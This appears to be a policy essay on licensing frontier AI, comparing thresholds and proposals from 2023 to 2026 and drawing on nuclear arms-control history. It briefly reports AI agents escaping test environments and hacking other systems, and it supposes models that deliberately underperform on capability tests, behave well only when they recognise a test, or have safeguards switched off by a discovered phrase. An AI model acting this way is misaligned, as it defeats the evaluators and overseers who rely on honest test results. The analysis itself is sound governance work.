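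### One model from application to withdrawal

Suppose a company called Heron plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the run will use about 3 × 10^26 operations. The law in this example requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. Heron would not pass that figure until day 29, but it has to apply before it starts because the planned total is above the limit.

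In the application, Heron describes the capabilities it expects the model to have, how it will protect the parameters from theft, and which tests it will run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could introduce this kind of licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches. Heron gets a development licence on condition that it pauses training twice to test the model.

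When training ends, an approved evaluator tests the model with its safeguards removed, to find out what someone who stole it could do with it, and then with the safeguards on. Suppose the unprotected model gives a biology graduate real help in making a dangerous virus, and the safeguards block 996 out of 1,000 attempts to get that help. The standard must already specify whether four failures in a thousand are acceptable, because the tests only measure the failure rate.

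Heron then submits a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Heron cannot argue that the model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, so it argues that the safeguards, identity checks and monitoring for repeated attempts make successful misuse very unlikely. On loss of control, it argues that the model could not escape from its computers even if it tried. The authority's staff look for gaps and find that the evaluator made all 1,000 attempts in English.

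The authority licenses the model for vetted laboratories and refuses a general release until Heron has tested other languages. If the new results are inconclusive, the authority continues to refuse a general release.

After release, Heron has to report serious incidents and apply again before it retrains the model or gives it powerful new tools. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that American aviation regulators issue one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. Copies of a model are identical, so the second certificate has no obvious equivalent. But customers connect different software and data to the model, and the regulator has to decide which of those changes need new approval.

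Six months later, a researcher finds a phrase that switches off the safeguards. The authority suspends the licence, and Heron cuts off access within an hour, which it can do only because the model runs on its own computers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of a model called LLaMA. Within a week people had posted them on several websites (Anderljung et al., *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023), and no regulator could have recalled those copies.

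### Thresholds set by compute, capability and size

Heron needed a licence because of the compute it planned to use. A law could also base the threshold on what a model can do or how large the company is.

| Threshold | When a regulator can apply it | How a developer could avoid it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Split the work between runs, or improve an existing model | Better algorithms produce dangerous models with less compute |
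| Capability | After at least some training | Test carelessly, or train the model to underperform | Tests become too easy, and new tools add abilities |
| Company size | Before training | Keep spending just below the limit, or set up a separate company | Falling costs let smaller firms build dangerous models |

Over time, a compute threshold can miss more dangerous models and cover more harmless ones, which regulators then have to examine. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so some fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips lead developers to train more ordinary models above it.

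A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but only a high test score is informative. A low score could mean that the model cannot do the task, that the tester did not find the right way to ask, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule based only on capability cannot require permission before training begins.

Lawmakers can use compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide what safeguards those models need. The European Union does something similar. Its law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, but a provider can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute if they are equally capable.

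Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition exempts small firms and universities, but it would also exempt a start-up that spent $900 million a year on research and had no revenue, however capable its model was. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

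Disagreements about definitions can delay a law even when its purpose has broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, finds a rough consensus on the outlines of regulation but continuing disputes over key terms and scope.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks in July 2023: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough for frontier models. A supervisor that could fine companies would be stronger, but it would punish violations after they happen, whereas a licence can prevent them. They would still reserve licences for the riskiest work, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate.

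On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for an independent licensing body. It would have covered advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The licences would have applied mainly to developers, which would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. A regulator could license developers more easily than it could approve every model, but a well-run company could still build a dangerous model.

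Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in August 2023 that an international organisation certify whole countries if their regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. American aviation regulators similarly assess how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to the United States.

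The plan gives governments a reason to join, because they would lose trade by staying out. It also would not require foreign inspectors to examine every company's models. But a government that wanted its companies to win could supervise them loosely, and the certifiers would have to detect this. The plan also leaves out military AI.

Anthropic's proposal came much later, in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and suggested modelling regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. He explained that he had supported only transparency laws until then because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thought Anthropic's Mythos model had ended that uncertainty for cyberattacks, and that biological risks might soon follow.

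Amodei wanted mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. Anthropic's framework offers several versions of this power. In one, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. In another, the agency would have to go to court.

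These limits make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but they give the evaluator enormous influence. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that an industry-wide fund pay the evaluators.

This is close to licensing but weaker, because a developer could release the model unless the agency acted to stop it.

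Amodei asked for more in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the laws he wanted:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
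3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal training and use is the largest change from June, because a model that helps build its successor can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

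For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

A simple calculation, which is not in Amodei's essay, shows how much time a wait might buy. Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast, and the company keeps working at the old speed during a wait of W. The successor arrives later by:

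W × (1 − 1/k)

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If each new model doubled the speed of research again, a 90-day wait would delay the next one by 45 days. If each made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 81 days. The rule therefore causes a longer delay the more AI speeds up research, which is when its supporters most want the rule.

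The AI Futures Project used a more detailed model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

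Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety has fallen behind. A regulator could measure that compute without judging a safety case.

| Proposal | What it would control | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide release, and possibly development, of the riskiest models | Fines or loss of a licence |
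| Altman, May 2023 | Work above a set scale of capability | Loss of a licence |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developers of advanced models and high-risk uses | Loss of a licence, and lawsuits |
| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | National regulation of civilian AI | Loss of trade |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release of models that fail outside tests | Fines and blocked releases |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Release, internal training and use, and the speed of progress | Blocked training or release |

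### What governments have enacted

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the code has no penalties of its own and that any fines come from the Act.

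The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

Providers can release a model without the Commission's approval, so this is not a licensing system. If the Commission's staff cannot decide whether a model is too dangerous, the model stays on sale.

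The Act may not cover much of a company's internal work either, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those cases could settle how much internal work the law covers.

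Another part of the Act resembles certification. Before selling AI for high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, companies have to show that it meets the legal requirements, though in many cases they assess themselves. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. So part of a middle regime was itself postponed, while the Commission's powers over frontier models began on time.

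No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. China comes closest to licensing releases. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials pay particular attention to political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The United States has no licensing law, although its Commerce Department briefly used export controls in June 2026 to require Anthropic to get a licence.

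A country that hosts few frontier developers has less reason to act alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on options for the United Kingdom, warns that strict and broad British rules could deny people useful technology without reducing global risks much. But it argues that frontier models are powerful enough to justify some regulation, and that the economic gains will probably come mostly from using AI rather than developing it. Rules for a few developers might therefore cost the economy less than critics fear.

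American licensing proposals have mostly become weaker. Congress enacted neither Altman's proposal nor the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill for a mandatory federal testing programme. It was milder than their licensing framework but would still have barred developers who refused to take part from releasing advanced models. The laws that California and New York adopted that year rely mainly on disclosure. In June 2026, officials who had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" produced a voluntary review.

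Licensing proposals shrank without Congress coming close to passing a pause, so the difficulty of a pause cannot explain all of this. A new administration, lobbying and the rivalry with China are more direct explanations. Amodei also moved in the opposite direction, from supporting disclosure to supporting a government power to block models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and say AI will be a top priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

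### Capture, weak tests and open models

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulator meant to restrain it. Large AI companies know more than officials do, can hire them later, and may welcome rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. If a licence costs $20 million per model, one licence would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the heads of two leading laboratories have made their own proposals.

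OpenAI published a proposal eight days before Anthropic's in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, set thresholds or choose assessors. A company could gain protection from state laws long before the federal system worked. Anthropic's framework would keep state laws in force unless Congress adopted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

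*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes defences including a waiting period before regulators can take industry jobs, panels with members from outside the industry, and technical staff within the agency. The paper would also protect small and open-source developers by putting lighter duties on less important systems. A high threshold spares the start-up its $20 million bill, but it does not stop the largest companies, which the regulator most needs to control, from shaping the rules.

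Licensing also depends on tests that may not work. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no robust and comprehensive set of methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. Three years later, Anthropic wrote in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. Companies could pass tests that reveal little, and the public might mistake a licence for proof of safety.

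Supporters of licensing reply that companies will pay for better tests if they cannot sell their models without them. That is plausible for misuse, since a tester can keep trying to make a model help with a weapon. It is less convincing for loss of control, where a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Lifland thinks the government will have to make contested judgements about blocking models because the science is poor, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

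Licensing is harder to reconcile with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, study and adapt. This openness helps academic researchers and reduces dependence on a few companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety that the restrictions are meant to protect. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, withdrawing its licence has little effect. A regulator that insists on being able to withdraw every model above the threshold will therefore ban open release of those models, even if legislators did not intend a ban.

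Anderljung and colleagues suggest a delay instead. Security researchers often keep a new flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it, and developers could similarly keep a frontier model closed until they had shown it was safe to release. This would preserve most of the benefits for models whose dangers become manageable with time. For a model that can help design a virus, the delay might have to last until society has much better defences against new diseases.

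### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

People who oppose a pause often say it would be too hard to enforce and propose mandatory tests instead, but some supporters of a halt think the tests would be harder to enforce. A test protects people only if failing it stops the model, so a licensing authority needs the power to stop AI development anyway. It also has to separate approved work from forbidden work, which a total ban avoids.

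They also argue that licensing makes breakout faster. Suppose the United States and China license frontier AI and keep their chips and existing models. If one of them leaves the agreement, it can immediately use its chips and models for forbidden purposes, and might need only days to adapt a model. If both had dismantled their large data centres and advanced chip factories, the one that left would need years to rebuild them, giving the other much longer to respond.

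This is a good argument for a very thorough halt. A pause that only forbids training above some amount of compute leaves the chips in place, so breakout would be nearly as fast as under licensing.

The argument also applies only once governments have agreed to the rule. Closing chip factories would be far more expensive for both countries than reviewing safety cases, and their leaders might never accept it. A government can begin licensing its own companies without waiting for its rival, and other countries can adopt compatible rules later. The government can enforce its licensing rules with the help of courts, tax records and whistleblowers, none of which it can count on in a rival country.

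Rival states that distrust each other may therefore find a halt easier to enforce than regulation. This argument is much weaker within one country, where a regulator can demand documents and send inspectors without revealing secrets to an enemy.

### When a licence works as a pause

A licensing law has the same effect as a pause if nobody can meet its standard. Suppose the authority asks Heron to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its model tries to sabotage its overseers in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so Heron would need about three million tests without a single sabotage attempt.

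Automated testing could manage that number. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If the model can distinguish tests from real work, three million clean results prove very little, and more tests won't help. Heron would then need another kind of evidence, perhaps from examining the model's internals. Until researchers knew how to produce such evidence, no company could honestly qualify.

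Some legislators want this effect. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for offenders. The ban would last as long as Congress or its regulators failed to agree on the safeguards.

Licensing can also cause an unplanned pause. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval. A frontier model that waited that long would be obsolete before its release. Europe's approval system for genetically modified crops has let very few reach its fields.

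A long gap between approvals does not prove that the regulator caused it. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years before 2012. Stricter safety rules had made reactors more expensive, but utilities had also stopped ordering them because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

When no company can qualify, legislators will come under pressure to lower the standard. In the meantime, the law's default determines whether companies can sell their products. When Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI were late, the EU postponed the duties and companies could keep selling. Under a licensing law, the same delay would have kept new products off the market until the standards were ready or legislators relaxed the requirement.

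## Nuclear weapons, where bans became partial limits

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to eliminate atomic bombs, and in 1958 they and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. Governments later settled for agreements that allowed some nuclear weapons work to continue. People on all sides of the AI pause debate cite these cases.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

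In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, so its plan is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

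In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to catch anyone who built them, but unanimously rejected the idea. Making fuel for power stations is largely the same work as making explosives for bombs, so a country could legally do most of what a bomb required. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the plant's operators, because they could not look for a factory whose design they had never heard of, and few first-rate scientists would want the job. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

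The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do research and run safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, since any uranium plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed.

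Even this radical plan therefore combined a ban on dangerous national programmes with licences for the rest, rather than banning atomic energy altogether. It also relied on the hope, which proved false, that chemists could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it worked in reactors but not readily in bombs.

The transition was the hardest part. Only the United States had bombs, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. Acheson's committee also estimated that the information disclosed first could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

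### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch revised the consultants' proposal to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might, by his estimate, build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

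Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days later. The two plans put the same steps in nearly opposite order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US stops making them and disposes of them once controls work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
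| Checking | The Authority inspects, and runs the dangerous plants | A committee works out the methods later |
| Punishment | No veto | The veto remains |

Each country wanted the other to take the risky step first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States did not know about its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

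The Soviet position on inspection then moved closer to the American one. In July, Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers.

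On 30 December, the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a triumph for the American plan and reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement. That was too hopeful, because Gromyko was still demanding an early ban on the bomb and the Soviet Union could block the whole plan in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan was dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

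### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that the veto mattered much, because only the threat of war could have stopped a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rules were.

Neither government wanted a deal enough to take large risks for one. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought they could win an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed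 Soviet targets for American bombers.

Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that a radical plan can become official policy within months if a new weapon and a recent war have shocked people enough, but that some of its supporters will be cynical. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and many officials valued the talks mainly as a way to blame Moscow. Secrecy also made the decisions worse. One American war plan from January 1946 assumed an arsenal of 196 bombs, when the country had about seven.

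They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, if better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, as they argue, its failure does not show that a pause would fail between rivals who both wanted one.

### Civil use under inspection

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. In December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace". *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes this as a bargain in which the United States would share civil nuclear technology and other countries would not develop weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civil uses of nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons.

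The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the bargain legally binding. It allows the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, but obliges all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they have a right to civil nuclear energy.

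Inspectors mainly check a country's records of its nuclear material against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much separated plutonium goes missing, the agency aims to find out within about a month, because a well-prepared country could turn it into a weapon in a few weeks.

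This resembles the system that the consultants rejected in 1946, since countries own the dangerous plants and inspectors watch them. Some of the consultants' fears came true. Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accepted those powers. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

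Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason there are so few. Allies such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection, and bombs are expensive.

The treaty is only partly a weakened Baruch Plan. It requires much less of the five recognised nuclear powers, but for more than 180 other countries it is a permanent and binding ban on nuclear weapons. The failure of 1946 also did not lead directly to either arrangement. Eisenhower's speech came seven years after the Baruch Plan, and by then the United States had other motives, including propaganda and selling reactors.

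### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The campaign against nuclear testing grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether they could monitor a test ban. They concluded that about 170 land stations and some ships could detect most explosions of at least 5 kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

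The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October 1958. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. The moratorium was a set of separate promises, with no treaty or inspectors. Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year, and kept extending the halt while talks on a treaty continued. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

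On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. It had clearly been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed two weeks later but was much less ready, and carried out only ten tests by the end of the year. Kennedy said in March 1962 that his country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

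This was a breakout, and the country that had prepared for it gained several months. But inspections might not have prevented it, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from its own military. Inspectors at the test sites might have noticed the preparations and given Washington time to prepare too. The moratorium still lasted about 34 months, nearly three times as long as Eisenhower had originally offered.

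### Seven inspections or three

A large test in the atmosphere was easy to detect because it spread radioactive debris around the world. A small underground test was harder to identify because it could resemble an earthquake. In 1959, American physicists calculated that a country could muffle the tremor by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

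The United States had asked for about 20 inspections a year and came down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He believed American officials had privately said this would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. Each side held out for its own terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model, but they also disagreed about what inspectors were for, because Khrushchev thought many of them would be spies.

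An example with invented numbers shows how the number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose 100 tremors a year in the Soviet Union looked suspicious, and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who investigated seven tremors at random would have a 53 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, compared with 27 per cent if they investigated three. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 7 and 3 per cent.

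Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of inspections would have guaranteed catching a single small test, though either might have deterred a long series.

### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

In 1962, the United States and Britain had proposed avoiding this problem by banning every kind of test except those underground. The Soviet Union refused at first but agreed in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

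The treaty was narrower than the moratorium, but it was legally binding and had no end date, although a country could leave with three months' notice. The three countries that negotiated it never again deliberately tested a weapon above ground. France and China stayed out and continued atmospheric testing, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

But the total number of tests did not fall. Most of these counts treat several near-simultaneous explosions as one test:

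| Period | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| All years before the treaty | About 330 | About 220 |
| All years after the treaty | About 700 | About 490 |

The two countries averaged about 31 tests a year in the 18 years before the treaty and about 41 a year in the 29 years after it, when they tested almost entirely underground.

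The difficulty of detection explains why the 1963 treaty exempted underground tests, but not why the exemption lasted so long. Military leaders and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and Kennedy promised the Senate a vigorous underground programme to win its support. By 1974, seismologists could detect explosions of a few kilotons at long range. That year the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, although they could have verified a much lower limit.

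### A comprehensive treaty that is not in force

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, the year negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Geneva negotiations required unanimity and ended without it. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. President Clinton signed the treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

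The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up. Nine have not done so:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

This is an example of the law of the least ambitious programme, but countries have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. Since 1996, India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out about ten declared tests between them. Before then, countries had carried out more than 2,000. North Korea's last test was in 2017.

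The restraint came under strain in late 2025, when both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

In early 2026, the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small test in June 2020. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the monitoring data are inconclusive. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site at short notice, but it is not yet in force, so countries still lack the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev quarrelled over. The monitoring network also has funding problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

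The moratoria may have held partly because the largest nuclear powers gave up little by stopping. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and can maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China had carried out only 45, so it would probably learn more from a new round. American restraint therefore looks more like self-interest than sacrifice, but the same reasoning does not explain why China stopped.

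### Whether the partial agreements succeeded

The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the comprehensive treaty, calls it one of the most successful agreements of its kind because it ended an era of nuclear explosions, even though it never took effect. Supporters can make a similar case for the earlier agreements. The 1963 treaty stopped most of the fallout at its source, and inspections helped keep the number of nuclear powers below ten. On this view, governments would have achieved neither result if they had held out for complete control. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the argument to AI and suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly.

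Critics can reply that the partial agreements left the main danger untouched. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 60,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s. The 1963 treaty may even have delayed a full test ban by ending the fallout that had drawn protests.

Whether these compromises count as successes depends on what else governments could have agreed on. If Kennedy and Khrushchev could have settled on five inspections a year, the partial ban may have allowed three decades of underground testing that a full ban would have prevented. But a full ban also had to get through the US Senate, where even the partial ban needed promises of more tests to pass. The case for calling the compromise a success is stronger for international control, since Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that took away his bomb.

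### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can scatter debris that other countries can detect. A training run gives no such sign, so verifying AI compute requires inspectors or devices at the site. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but better algorithms make them a less dependable target for inspectors.

Governments also owned the bombs and the test sites, so once Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed, they could order their own employees to comply. A government that agreed to pause AI would have to impose the pause on private companies, which can lobby and sue.

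AI companies would also have more to lose from a pause, because a training run leads directly to a product, while a nuclear test explosion earns nobody money. The economic value of nuclear technology was in electricity and medicine, and the IAEA's bargain protected those uses. The valuable uses of AI are harder to separate from the dangerous ones because the same model can do both.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more bombs once it can survive an attack and strike back, but AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what the bomb could do before the talks began.

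A more even balance of power makes an AI agreement easier than early nuclear control was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, and cites work concluding that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so almost any first step favoured one side. The United States and China both have advanced AI, and recent estimates put the gap between them at months. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the conditions that might have made a deal possible in 1946, because equal rivals can more easily agree to give up the same thing at the same time.

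## Pauses in biotechnology and the rules that replaced them

Biologists have stopped parts of their own work several times since the 1970s, without treaties or inspectors. Governments have also halted research funding and the approval of new crops. Some of these pauses ended in looser rules, but others ended in more detailed or stricter ones.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species. They usually copied this "recombinant" DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour-causing viruses.

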